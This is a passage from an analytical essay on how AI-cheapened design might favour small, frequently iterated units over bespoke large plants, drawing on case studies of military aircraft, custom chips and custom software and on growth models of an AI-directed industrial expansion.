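### Iteration cycles

In an invented example, one company makes a small machine that takes 8 weeks to design, 2 to build and 2 to test. Another builds large plants that take 2 years to design, 5 to build and 1 to test. AI then makes design eight times faster for both.

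| | Small unit | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Design time, before and after | 8 weeks → 1 week | 2 years → 3 months |
| Building and testing | 4 weeks | 6 years |
| Full cycle, before and after | 12 weeks → 5 weeks | 8 years → 6.25 years |
| Number of cycles, before and after | 4.3 → 10.4 a year | 1.25 → 1.6 a decade |
| Speed-up | 2.4 times | 1.28 times |

The small unit speeds up more because design took two thirds of its cycle, compared with a quarter for the large plant. If design takes a share s of the cycle and becomes k times faster, the speed-up is

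1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Unit size affects this ratio only through s. If a small machine takes 2 weeks to design and 10 to build and test, faster design would make its cycle only 1.17 times as fast, a smaller gain than the large plant's. Approvals also limit the gain. If every version of the original small machine needed a 12-week approval, faster design would raise the number of cycles only from 2.2 to 3.1 a year. A small reactor may therefore gain much less than a small pump.

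The difference in the number of cycles matters more than the difference in speed-up. Over ten years, faster design gives the small machine's maker about 61 extra cycles and the plant builder less than half of one. If each cycle cuts the small machine's cost by 1%, its cost falls by 65% over the decade instead of 35%. To match that, the plant builder would have to cut costs by nearly half in every cycle.

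This comparison overstates the small machine's advantage, because improvements get harder to find as a design matures. Engineers can also put hundreds of changes into the next large plant at once, but if it performs badly, they may struggle to tell which change caused the problem.

### Trying several versions at once

Companies can also test several designs in parallel and keep the best. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, explain why this is easier with a modular design, which divides a product into parts that engineers can change separately. Design rules fix how the parts fit together. In a refrigerator, the rules might fix the compressor's size, voltage and pipe connections, and leave the rest to its designers. If they find a better compressor, the company can use it without redesigning the door.

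Clark and Baldwin value this freedom as an option, which is a right to do something without an obligation to do it. The company adopts a new compressor only if it beats the old one, so a bad attempt costs no more than the attempt itself. Uncertainty therefore makes experiments more valuable: a wider spread of results includes better ones, and the company can discard the worse ones. In simplified form, the net value of trying k versions of a module is

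σ × Q(k) − c × k − z

Here σ is the module's technical potential, meaning how much value varies between versions. Q(k) is the expected best of k attempts, in standard deviations above the average. c is the cost of designing, building and testing one version, and z is the cost of adapting other modules to the change. Clark and Baldwin's *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* (2002) argues that design projects have this structure when their results are uncertain, people can rank the results afterward, and better results are worth more money.

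If the quality of the attempts follows a bell curve, Q(k) grows quickly at first and then very slowly:

| Versions tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

The first nine extra versions add 1.5 standard deviations, the next 90 add 1.0, and the next 900 add 0.7. Returns may diminish even faster with AI, because these figures are for independent attempts, and a hundred designs from the same model may resemble each other and share the same weaknesses.

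The next table applies the formula to a module for which one standard deviation is worth $1 million and z is zero.

| Design cost per version | Cost to build and test each version | Best number of versions | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $50,000 | 4 | $0.43 million |
| $10,000 | $50,000 | 9 | $0.95 million |
| Free | $50,000 | 10 | $1.04 million |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | 28 | $1.59 million |

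Making design ten times cheaper more than doubles the gain. Cutting design costs further, even to zero, adds little, and the company does much better if it can also make building and testing cheaper. This favors small units, because a test copy of a large plant could cost $1 billion.

Large power stations also contain modules, such as pumps, valves and control programs. Their builders can test different versions of each module separately, so they benefit from cheap design too. But makers of small units can also test the whole product, including how its parts affect each other.

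These interactions also determine how much each attempt achieves. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) models engineers who change one component at a time. Each change also alters the cost of every component that depends on it, and the engineers keep the change only if the total cost falls. On average, cost then falls in proportion to

(number of attempts)^(−1 ÷ (d × γ))

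where d is the number of components that each change affects, and γ is the difficulty of improving a single component. Suppose γ is 1 and a company makes 2.4 times as many attempts as before. If each change affects only one component, the product ends up 58% cheaper than it would have been. If each change affects five, it ends up only 16% cheaper. Cheap design should therefore help simple technologies more than complex ones, even when both can go through the same number of cycles.

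Engineers could use AI to redesign a complex plant so that its parts depend less on each other. But *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* found in simulations that dividing a system into too many modules led to endless changes that did not improve performance.

### When tests become the limit

If AI produces a hundred designs and a company can test only ten, the extra designs help only if the company can pick out the most promising ones to test. Chip designers already face this problem. *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera et al., 2026) reports that AI agents can work on tens or even hundreds of chip designs in parallel, while individual design steps take anywhere from milliseconds to days. To check a processor that agents had modified, the researchers ran a test suite of more than 25 trillion instructions on a simulated version. At 100 million instructions a second, that would take almost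 three days on one machine, though several machines can share the work.

Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, argues that more designs can slow a project down. Agents may produce more versions than engineers and testing software can check, so fewer changes get approved. Wang also points out that a one-line change can affect much of a chip's physical layout, so engineers have to repeat many earlier checks. The essay offers a framework but no measurements from real projects.

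Chips also show that a small product can have a long iteration cycle. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first fabricated chips. Fabricating a corrected version usually takes months, so a mistake missed in the checks can cause a long delay.

Rocket engines are closer to the invented small machine. Josefine Lissner of Leap 71, whose software designs engines, told the University of Sheffield that one of the company's early engines took less than two weeks to design, compared with months or years in traditional engineering. Leap 71 has since said that it fired a new engine about once every four weeks over 18 months. That is very fast for rocket hardware, and it suggests that design is no longer the slowest step, although a lack of money or customers could also limit the number of tests.

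Assembly can be the slow step in robot development. *RAPID* (2026) notes that researchers who design a robot's body and software together work almost entirely in simulation because physical trials cost too much. But a change that helps in simulation may not help the real robot. *RAPID* introduces parts that fit together like wooden joints, which makes the hardware easier to change and cuts the time to set up each new version from minutes to seconds.

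Even reactor developers can now complete a first test quickly if the reactor is small. In August 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy chose 11 projects for a program to speed up the approval and construction of test reactors. By July 4, 2026, four of the reactors had reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself (World Nuclear News, *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline*, 2026). The company Aalo took less than eight months from groundbreaking to criticality. *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (Patel, 2026) reports that a fifth reactor, built by Oklo in Texas, reached criticality by early August.

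These reactors are weaker evidence for the iteration argument than their speed suggests. Aalo's reactor ran at zero power, so the test did not show whether the plant could remove heat or generate electricity over years of operation. Aalo plans to produce 10 megawatts of electricity from its next reactor in 2027. Until developers build improved versions, these reactors show only that the first cycle can be short. Special government approval also helped the developers move quickly, and how much AI contributed is unclear.

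### Small energy technologies so far

Past data on energy technologies fit the argument for small units only loosely. Wilson and colleagues compared the size or cost of one unit with how fast each technology got cheaper and how fast it spread. They measured spread, or diffusion, as the number of years a technology took to go from 1% to 50% of its market. The sample sizes below are estimates based on the published p-values.

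| Relationship | R² | Approximate number of technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller units, higher learning rate per doubling of capacity | 0.33 | 31 |
| Smaller units, higher learning rate per doubling of the number of units | 0.33 | 15 |
| Cheaper units, faster diffusion | 0.22 | 35 |

R² is the share of the variation that a relationship accounts for, so differences in unit size account for a third of the variation in learning rates, and differences in unit cost account for about a fifth of the variation in diffusion time. Some technologies are clear exceptions. Cars are fairly small units, but they spread slowly because they required new roads and changes in how people lived. Nuclear power and equipment that removes sulfur from exhaust gas got more expensive with experience, but still spread because governments supported them.

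Wilson and colleagues warn that their comparisons leave out other causes, such as how profitable each technology was. Small technologies also tend to have fewer parts (R² of 0.77), so their simplicity may explain some of the faster learning. And because the data come from different technologies, they can't show what would happen if a company made a smaller version of the same plant.

The sample also provides little evidence about products that have no small substitute. Solar modules can replace at least part of a power station's output, but Wilson and colleagues mention long-distance flights, steel and cement as cases that lack small alternatives. Many small units can also be harder to coordinate than a few large ones.

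Cheaper units also have shorter lifetimes (R² of 0.80), so owners replace them sooner and can adopt better designs, though this creates more waste. In data on 350 electricity projects, cost overruns tended to get worse as hydroelectric, nuclear and fossil-fuel plants got larger, but not as solar and wind farms did. Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference to modular construction with standardized units. That explanation supports repeating a design more than constantly changing it.

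### Fewer operators for small units

AI can also help small units by making them cheaper to run. *Small Modular Infrastructure* uses American power plants as a case study to argue that large units cost less to operate mainly because they need less labor, and that cheap automation can remove this advantage.

Suppose a 1,000-megawatt plant needs five operators per shift, and a hundred 10-megawatt units each need one per shift. With five crews to cover the whole week, the large plant needs 25 operators and the small units need 500. If each operator costs $100,000 a year and the plants run 90% of the time, operators add about $0.30 per megawatt-hour at the large plant and $6.30 at the small ones. If automation lets one person supervise 20 small units, they also need only 25 operators, and the costs are equal.

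Columbia Business School's *Building Small* (2012), a press release about the same research, lists design costs among the other advantages of large units. It also cites supercomputers as a precedent for the switch to small units. Supercomputer makers built ever more powerful specialized processors until the mid-1990s, when they found it cheaper to combine many mass-produced processors from the personal computer industry.

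Large plants may keep their economies of unit scale. A large turbine, for example, may still use less fuel per megawatt-hour than a small one. The case for small units in *Small Modular Infrastructure* doesn't depend on cheap design, since the paper dates from 2013, before AI could design plants.

### Redesign and mass production

A company that changes its product ten times a year can lose much of what it gains from making the same thing repeatedly. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 units a year at a learning rate of 10%. If it switches to a new design every 1,000 units and has to relearn everything, the last unit of each design costs 42% more than the 10,000th unit of a single design would, and few redesigns improve a product enough to make up for that.

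The loss is much smaller if each redesign changes only one module. If that module accounts for a tenth of the production cost, the loss is about 4%. The company could also test ten prototypes a year but change the mass-produced model only once, using the best results from all ten. Customers would wait longer for each improvement, but the factory could still make long runs.

According to Wilson and colleagues, standardization makes mass production worthwhile because manufacturers settle on one dominant design and then improve how they make it. They add that standardized parts still allow variety, since customers can arrange identical solar modules in many ways. Cheap design may therefore lead to many more prototypes of small products but not many more versions on sale. Machines that switch easily between designs, such as 3D printers, would make it easier to sell more versions.

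### Better simulation for large plants

Large plants could gain more than small units from better simulation, because their builders have so few opportunities to test physically. Suppose AI produces 100 designs, and a simulation's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with how the designs would perform in reality. If the company builds the design with the best score, its expected performance is

0.6 × Q(100) = 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 standard deviations above average

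That is as good as building and testing ten designs at random. The next table compares a large plant, whose builder can't test any full-scale prototypes, with a small unit, whose maker can test ten. The figures are standard deviations above average.

| | Without simulation | With simulation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large plant: choose one of 100 designs | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Small unit: test ten of 100 designs | 1.5 | About 2.3 | About 0.8 |

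The small unit still ends up ahead in this example, but the large plant gains nearly twice as much. The result depends on the simulation's accuracy. If the correlation is only 0.2 for the large plant, its gain falls to 0.5. Inaccuracy is a serious problem for the most complex plants, which are especially hard to simulate according to Malhotra and Schmidt's typology. Makers of small units can also correct their simulations with data from frequent tests, while a plant builder may wait years for the same data.

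Simulation can already do a lot in the design of a large structure, such as a floating wind turbine. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to design the foundation for a 20-megawatt floating turbine. The agents ran software that removed material from lightly stressed areas, resized the remaining parts, and simulated the effects of wind and waves. When a calculation failed or a part was too weak, the agents changed the settings or the design and tried again.

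The researchers compared the result with TuQiang, a foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years. The AI design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than TuQiang's 278. Its estimated capital cost is also 8.1% lower, which would save about 32 million yuan on one turbine. The China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures, gave the design approval in principle after three rounds of questions and some revisions.

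Approval in principle covers only the concept. People still have to complete the detailed design and plan the construction, and nobody has yet built the AI-designed foundation to check its cost or performance. Yu and colleagues also say the approval shows that their automatic scoring system can predict what certifiers will accept. But they submitted only the highest-scoring design, so they can't know whether certifiers would have rejected lower-scoring ones.

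The method works best when engineers already have reliable simulations and clear rules for what counts as safe. Even for this foundation, Yu and colleagues say that breaking waves and other extreme conditions require either tests in a wave basin or calculations that need a prohibitive amount of computing, and that only a full-scale prototype can show whether the design would survive a typhoon. Better simulation can help builders choose which large design to try, but they may still have to wait years for a storm to test it.

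## What happened in industries where design became cheaper?

Cheaper design has not led the US Air Force to buy many short runs of different aircraft. Custom computer chips and custom software have spread further, mainly where the buyer is very large or a mistake is cheap to fix. None of these industries fully tests what AI might do to industrial plants, but each shows which costs remain when design gets cheaper.

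### The Digital Century Series

Digital engineering means designing an aircraft, simulating its flight and planning its assembly in connected computer models. Around 2019 Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of purchasing, argued that this would make short production runs affordable. Under his plan, the Air Force would buy a new fighter design every few years, in lots of 50 to 100, and retire each one early. He called it the Digital Century Series, after a group of American fighters from the 1950s. Another motive, according to an interview in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A New Way to Build Fighters*, was the fear that another program like the F-35 would drive companies out of the fighter business.

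The original Century Series was partly an experiment. According to CSIS's *The Air Force Digital Century Series*, companies also developed at least four designs that never went into production, and several of the designs that were produced had heavy losses in accidents and combat. CSIS argues that parallel projects were still useful because some of the technology was likely to work.

Roper's *There is No Spoon* (2020) gives the fullest calculation. It compares two ways of keeping 150 fighters available, both using digital engineering. In the first, the Air Force buys one design and flies it for 30 years. In the second, it buys 87 aircraft of a new or derivative design every eight years and retires them after 18 years.

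| Type of cost | Change under the short-run plan |
|---|---|
| Development | +17% |
| Production | +28% |
| Modernization | −75% |
| Operation and maintenance | −48% |
| Total | None |

The savings that pay for the variety in this calculation come from retiring aircraft before they get old, not from digital design. Development and production both cost more. According to Roper, upkeep costs grow 3–7% a year for aircraft 15 years or older. At 5%, they double between the ages of 15 and 30. But the Air Force could also keep its fleet young by replacing old aircraft with new copies of the same design. That would avoid much of the extra development cost, though the Air Force would still have to pay for upgrades.

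The 28% rise in production cost is plausible. If the Air Force split an order for 351 aircraft into four designs, it would buy about 88 of each. At a learning rate of 10%, the average aircraft would cost about 23% more to build.

Some officials soon doubted the plan's savings. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Pentagon's cost analysts expected traditional methods to cost about 10% less, while the Air Force's estimate was more favorable to the plan. Lieutenant General Duke Richardson, a senior purchasing official, attributed the difference to assumptions, such as how fast upkeep costs grow and how many years to count. Richardson still saw merit in the idea, but the Air Force postponed the decision. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, called Roper's savings "highly optimistic".

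A commentary in Breaking Defense (2020) argued that the Air Force should use rapid redesign to learn about unmanned aircraft, where the technology was new, rather than to make small improvements to manned fighters.

By 2023 Kendall was calling digital engineering itself "over-hyped". He estimated that it saved about 20% in time and money, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The War Zone's *Air Force Boss Gives Reality Check On “Over-Hyped” Digital Engineering Revolution* quotes him calling this a "ballpark number" and describing unsuccessful attempts to get good data. He told Defense One (2023) that engineers can be very confident in a digital design that slightly improves an existing one, but that digital methods cannot replace testing.

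The Air Force has not ordered a series of short-run fighters. Air Force Secretary Kendall paused work on the next fighter in 2024 for lack of money, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Air Force Secretary Didn’t Include NGAD in His 2026 Budget Plan*. President Trump announced the fighter, named the F-47, in March 2025.

### The T-7A trainer

Roper's main example was the T-7A Red Hawk, a training jet that Boeing designed with the Swedish company Saab. In 2020 the Air Force tried to rename it the "eT-7" (Defense News, *Future fighter program poses key test for US Air Force’s design method*, 2023).

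The project went well at first. According to the National Academies' *Digital Transformation in the Department of the Air Force* (2025), Boeing and Saab went from the start of design to first flight in less than three years. Boeing designed the front of the fuselage in St. Louis, and Saab designed the rear in Sweden. The first time workers joined the two sections, it took them 30 minutes, while the job typically takes several days. The largest error in the aircraft's outer shape was 0.007 inches, compared with 0.25 inches on earlier prototypes.

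Much of this came from a method in which suppliers use digital models to drill every fastener hole before the parts reach the factory. The US Government Accountability Office's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023) reports that, according to Boeing, the method cut assembly hours by 80%. This is the best evidence from the T-7A in favor of variety, because a company loses less by switching to a new design if the first aircraft goes together almost as quickly as the hundredth. In the break-even model, better design tools would then lower r, the saving from repetition, as well as the design cost.

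Testing and approval took much longer than Boeing and the Air Force had planned. The dates below come from *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), except for the actual production approval date, which comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C*.

| Milestone | Earlier deadline | Actual or current date |
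|---|---|---|
| Approval to start production | December 2023 | April 2026 |
| Decision on full-rate production | September 2025 | Fiscal year 2029 |

GAO's 2023 audit found the program nearly ten years behind its first estimate. Part of that delay came from Air Force decisions about funding and priorities before Boeing won the contract in 2018, so problems with the design can't account for all of it.

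The ejection system was one of the main problems, because the original version did not meet the Air Force's minimum safety requirements. Engineers test the system by putting instrumented dummies in a cockpit on a sled, pushing it along rails at high speed and firing the seats. The program had completed 17 of 22 of these tests by late 2025. At the highest angles of attack, when the nose points steeply upward relative to the airflow, the jet also behaved differently than the models had predicted. The National Academies suggest that better use of digital tools might have exposed both problems earlier, but add that models are less reliable near the limits of what an aircraft can do.

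The quick first flight also represented less progress than it seemed to. DOT&E considers the first two prototypes substantially different from the later test aircraft, even though the outer shape barely changed, so it will not use data from those prototypes in its final evaluation.

GAO (2026) expects most of the development testing to finish by April 2028 and the lower-priority tests by May 2029. It attributes the latest delays mainly to extra engineering analysis, software that took longer than expected, and test aircraft that could not fly because of problems with maintenance staff and spare parts. AI could plausibly speed up the analysis and the software, but it could do less about missing parts.

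The estimated cost of the T-7 trainer program rose 11% in a year, which officials attributed mostly to contract changes, support costs and inflation. Boeing has lost $3.2 billion on the trainer, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force’s T-7 Red Hawk* (2026). For comparison, the 2018 development order was worth $813 million. Boeing works at a fixed price and bears the overruns, so its losses show that the work cost far more than it expected, but not that a traditionally designed trainer would have been cheaper.

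As of June 2026 the jet still could not fly in the rain, because some outside panels did not seal properly. A more serious problem is that, according to internal Air Force documents, Boeing failed to require certain data from its suppliers about components whose failure could kill someone. Officials therefore cannot be sure that each component meets its specification or know when to inspect it. They expect the first 82 aircraft to fly with a "serious" airworthiness risk, the second-highest level. Air Force officials reply that such gaps are not uncommon and that some of the parts, including the engine, are well proven.

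Roper wrote in 2020 that the T-7A had a consistent "digital thread", meaning linked data covering design, production, testing and maintenance. GAO's 2026 assessment finds that the program has no digital thread and no plans to create one. Boeing has detailed models, but the contract did not require it to deliver them all to the Air Force. Breaking Defense's *‘High risk’ sustainment* reports that an internal presentation in March 2026 rated the jet's upkeep "high risk". A fleet of several short-run designs would need separate part records, spares and repair instructions for each design.

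The Air Force still plans to buy 351 T-7As of one basic design. It has ordered the first 14, with spares and support, for $219 million, and Janes reports a request for $529.5 million to buy 23 more. As of November 2026, the trainer had not formally entered service, but it could do so in 2027 (Seck 2026, *Too easy to fly?*).

Boeing decided not to compete to build the Navy's new trainer, even though cheap design should have made it easier to offer a modified T-7A. *Boeing bows out of Navy's new trainer jet competition* (Stancy and Marrow, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the Air Force version does not meet the Navy's requirements. This is a clear case of poor fit that cheaper design did not remove, although losses on the first contract may also have made Boeing more cautious.

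A jet resembles a chemical plant or a reactor in that it has many interacting parts from different suppliers and needs official approval before use. But factories build jets in the hundreds, and a trainer has one main customer, whose contract can matter as much as the engineering. The tools also predate today's AI. If design became only 20% cheaper, as Kendall guessed, the program is weak evidence of what would happen if it became ten times cheaper. It is better evidence about testing, supplier data and upkeep, which stayed expensive even though design and assembly went quickly.

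### Custom chips

Chip companies have used software to lay out and check circuits for decades. The software made each transistor far cheaper to design, but companies used the savings to build more complicated chips. International Business Strategies, a consultancy, estimated that designing a chip costs about $50 million for a 28-nanometer manufacturing process and about $540 million for the much newer 5-nanometer process. These estimates include software, checking and prototypes. A company that reuses existing circuit blocks can spend much less.

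A buyer can either use a general chip, such as a graphics processor that runs many kinds of program, or pay for a custom chip that does one job more efficiently. The custom chip breaks even when

number of general chips replaced = one-time costs ÷ saving per general chip replaced

A hypothetical custom chip costs $400 million to design, plus $80 million for prototypes, tests and masks (the patterned plates a factory uses to print circuits onto silicon). Two of these custom chips, at $6,000 each, can do the work of one $20,000 general chip, so the buyer saves $8,000 for every general chip replaced. The table also shows a cheap chip for household devices, where a custom version with the same one-time costs saves $5.

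| Design cost | Break-even for the $20,000 chip | Break-even for the cheap chip |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 60,000 | 96 million |
| $40 million | 15,000 | 24 million |
| Free | 10,000 | 16 million |

Making design ten times cheaper lowers the break-even volume by three quarters. Masks, prototypes and tests then account for most of the one-time cost, so making design free would cut only a third of the remaining volume. Makers of cheap devices can often use an older manufacturing process, where both design and masks cost less, so their break-even volume is usually lower than the one in the table.

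*ASIC Clouds* (Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues, 2016) proposes a similar rule for data centers. A custom chip is likely to save money if the owner would spend at least twice the chip's one-time cost running the computation on general chips, and the custom chip at least halves the cost of each calculation. Suppose the one-time cost is $100 million and the computation costs $200 million on general chips. A custom chip that halves the running cost to $100 million brings the total to $200 million, so the owner breaks even.

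AI agents can now do much of the design of a simple chip. *Design Conductor* (2026) describes an agent that turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a small processor in 12 hours. But nobody could fabricate it, because the layout was for an academic model of a 7-nanometer process that no factory uses. Commercial chips are far more complex, and their designers would still face the slow checks and fabrication that Cui and colleagues and Wang describe.

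Custom chips have become a large business, but their share of the market is harder to judge. The research firm TrendForce forecast in January 2026 that servers with custom chips would make up about 28% of AI server shipments that year. Revenue has shifted less toward custom chips. Broadcom, which helps companies such as Google develop them, increased its AI revenue by 65% to about $20 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. Nvidia's data center revenue, mostly from general-purpose AI chips and the equipment that connects them, was more than nine times as large and grew about as fast in a fiscal year that ended three months later.

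Cheap design is probably not the main reason for the growth in custom AI chips. Google began using its own in 2015, long before AI agents could design a processor. The largest buyers, including Google and Amazon, need so many chips that they can recover a very high design cost. Cheaper design should matter more to companies that need tens of thousands of chips, because those companies are near the point where a custom chip breaks even.

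Chip factories remain standardized. A contract manufacturer prints different customers' chips with the same machines, on wafers of the same size, and every customer has to follow the same design rules. A new design needs new masks but not a new factory. This makes chips a poor comparison for a bespoke refinery and a better one for small machines that a flexible factory can produce.

The chip factory, which can cost around $20 billion, is a closer comparison for a plant. Under Intel's "Copy Exactly!" policy, engineers reproduce a working production line at other sites, down to details such as pipe lengths. Small differences can ruin chips in ways that are hard to trace, so Intel preferred to copy even the features that might not matter. It did this even though the chip industry had some of the best design software in the world.

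### Custom software

Software is the extreme case because another copy costs almost nothing to make. A packaged program spreads its design cost over thousands of customers, but there are no construction crews to train or molds to reuse, so cheap design should favor bespoke products here if it does anywhere. AI now writes much of the world's new code, and many people have predicted that companies will stop renting packaged programs and generate their own.

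In a 2026 survey by Retool, 35% of respondents said their organizations had replaced at least one packaged tool with custom software. Retool sells a platform for building such software, so its respondents may be unusually interested in it. Replacing one tool is also a small change for a company that may use a hundred. Investors took the threat to packaged software seriously, and shares in software companies fell sharply in February 2026, but customers may not behave as investors expected.

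Klarna, a Swedish payments company, for example, stopped using Salesforce's customer-management software and moved much of its data into its own system. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said that most companies probably would not do the same and that he expected a few software suppliers to take over more of the market.

Maintenance explains much of the hesitation. Robert Glass, a software engineer who reviewed the research in 2001, put it at 40–80% of the total cost of software. Most of that work was adding and changing features rather than fixing errors. For example, a company might choose between a packaged program that costs $200,000 a year and a custom program that used to cost $1 million to write and $200,000 a year to maintain.

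| Option | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Packaged program | $1 million |
| Custom program before AI | $2 million |
| Custom, ten times cheaper to write, same upkeep | $1.1 million |
| Custom, ten times cheaper to write, half the upkeep | $0.6 million |

The package is still slightly cheaper if AI only writes the first version, but the custom program becomes cheaper if AI also reduces maintenance costs. Those costs should fall, because AI can change code, update documents and test fixes. Somebody still has to decide what the program should do, keep it connected to other systems and respond when it fails at night.

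Keeping custom software secure is another continuing cost. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 AI models coding tasks in which a known type of security flaw was possible, and 45% of the results contained one. Newer models may do better, and AI can also help find flaws. But the owner of a custom program is solely responsible for finding and fixing its flaws, while the supplier of a packaged program can fix a flaw once for all its customers.

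Software packages can also expose many users to the same fault, like the cracked pipes in French reactors. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Suppliers of packaged software can also respond to cheap design. Each extra copy costs them almost nothing, so they can cut prices when customers threaten to leave. They can also use AI to adapt a standard program to each customer, which reduces the poor fit that made custom programs attractive. Many companies will probably use a packaged core for tasks such as payroll and accounting, with custom programs around it. This resembles the standard plant with adapted parts, although a badly placed pipe is much harder to fix than a bad program, which companies can correct in minutes.

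### Variety, production runs and the new limits

The three industries differ in how much of the remaining cost returns with each new design:

| | Military aircraft | Chips | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did variety rise? | No series of short-run fighters | Yes, especially among large buyers of AI chips | Probably, mostly in smaller internal tools |
| Did production runs shrink? | No: 351 trainers of one basic design | No clear sign: large buyers still need long runs | For custom tools, yes: many have a single customer |
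| Main limit after design | Testing, approval, supplier data and upkeep | Checking, masks and fabrication | Upkeep, security and responsibility |

Variety rose most where a company could make a new product without new production equipment. A computer can run many different programs and a chip factory can print many different circuits, but an aircraft maker needs new parts, tests and spares for each design. Most industrial plants are more like aircraft, although a flexible factory could make different versions of some of their components without new equipment.

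These examples may be too early to show the full effect of AI. Capable AI agents are new, while the T-7A dates from the 2010s and a chip can take years to reach the market. Companies may also keep packaged software until their contracts expire. More variety could appear later, especially if AI makes testing and maintenance cheaper too. So far, there is little evidence that companies switch to bespoke products as soon as design gets cheaper, even in software, where switching is least risky.

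## How would the choice affect the speed of an AI-directed industrial expansion?

In an industrial explosion, a plant that takes years to open also delays the plants that depend on its output. Cheap design labor would speed up the expansion most if it led companies to build things that start producing within months. If it led them to build bespoke plants that take longer, it could slow the expansion, even if each plant worked better once open.

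### Three stages of expansion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides the expansion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phone cameras and advising them. The note estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies three rough factors: workers who are twice as productive, firms that are three times as productive, and twice as many manual workers, because AI has taken over office jobs. A forum summary of the note says this increase could happen within a few years.

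Forethought's factor of three for better-run firms looks high. The third part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on how fast an automated economy could grow, reports that an American factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average factory. Only about a third of the spread between factories comes from problems that AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management. Forethought's figure is for the very best firms, so the two are not directly comparable, but they suggest quite different gains.

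In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Forethought estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year with today's physical technology. One of its methods starts from American manufacturers, whose buildings and machines are worth about twice the value they add each year. That implies a doubling time of two years, which round-the-clock operation and better management might shorten. The other method starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year. The robot pays for itself in five months, but the estimate rises to about a year because the robots also need new factories, which cost more if builders rush them.

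The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines copy themselves in days or weeks. Most of the evidence for this speed comes from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought argues that smaller objects are generally faster to build, which would favor granular technology. Living things show that fast copying is physically possible, but they don't show that engineers could design machines to do it.

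### Binder's input-output calculation

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines the second stage in more detail. Its author, Damon Binder, is a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the steel and electricity that go into a dollar's worth of machinery.

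The calculation covers 398 industries. For each one, Binder adds data on how much equipment it uses and how fast that equipment wears out, then replaces the workers with robots and computing. Binder then finds the mix of industries that can expand fastest if the economy reinvests everything it makes. Economists call that mix's rate of expansion the von Neumann growth rate.

These are continuous growth rates, so the doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the rate. The table shows how the result changes as Binder makes the model more realistic, with plants running around the clock except for necessary downtime.

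| Assumptions, added one at a time | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New equipment and buildings take time to start producing | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robots are a small part of the cost. Binder assumes that each one costs $30,000 and replaces labor that costs $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate in the second row falls from 0.79 to 0.46. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction makes up 20%, compared with 5% today.

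Binder's model assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, and that AI replaces human engineers at lower cost but doesn't design better plants. The model therefore can't show whether standardized or bespoke plants would allow faster growth, and its tables describe average industries, which include both. It does show how much growth depends on the time that new capital takes to start producing.

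### Growth and the lag

Suppose each dollar of capital produces r dollars of new capital a year, and the new capital starts producing T years later. In an economy growing steadily at rate g, investment T years ago was smaller than investment today by a factor of exp(gT). Growth is therefore g = r × exp(−gT), or

g·exp(gT) = r

Binder uses this simple model to explain why delays matter more in a fast-growing economy. T is the effective lag, the average time between spending money on a plant and getting output from it. This lag is about half the construction time, because builders spend the money gradually. The table uses r = 1, so each dollar of capital produces a dollar of new capital per year.

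| Effective lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Yield (r) needed to grow at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.7 years | 0.7 |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 1.0 |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 1.2 years | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 1.6 years | 2.9 |
| 5 years | 0.27 | 2.6 years | 24 |

To support the same growth, a plant with a five-year lag would have to yield about 24 times as much per dollar as a plant with a half-year lag. Better design is very unlikely to make up that difference. The five-year case is extreme, because it corresponds to about ten years of construction. A reactor that takes six years to build has an effective lag of about three years and would need 5.8 times the yield per dollar of the half-year plant.

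Higher yields also raise growth less when plants have a longer lag. Doubling the yield, r, raises growth by 61% when the lag is half a year and by 32% when it is five years.

In Binder's full model, growth falls less steeply. With no lag on equipment, it changes with the effective lag on buildings and other structures as follows:

| Lag on structures | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
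| 3 months | 0.73 |
| 6 months | 0.68 |
| 1 year | 0.60 |
| 2 years | 0.49 |

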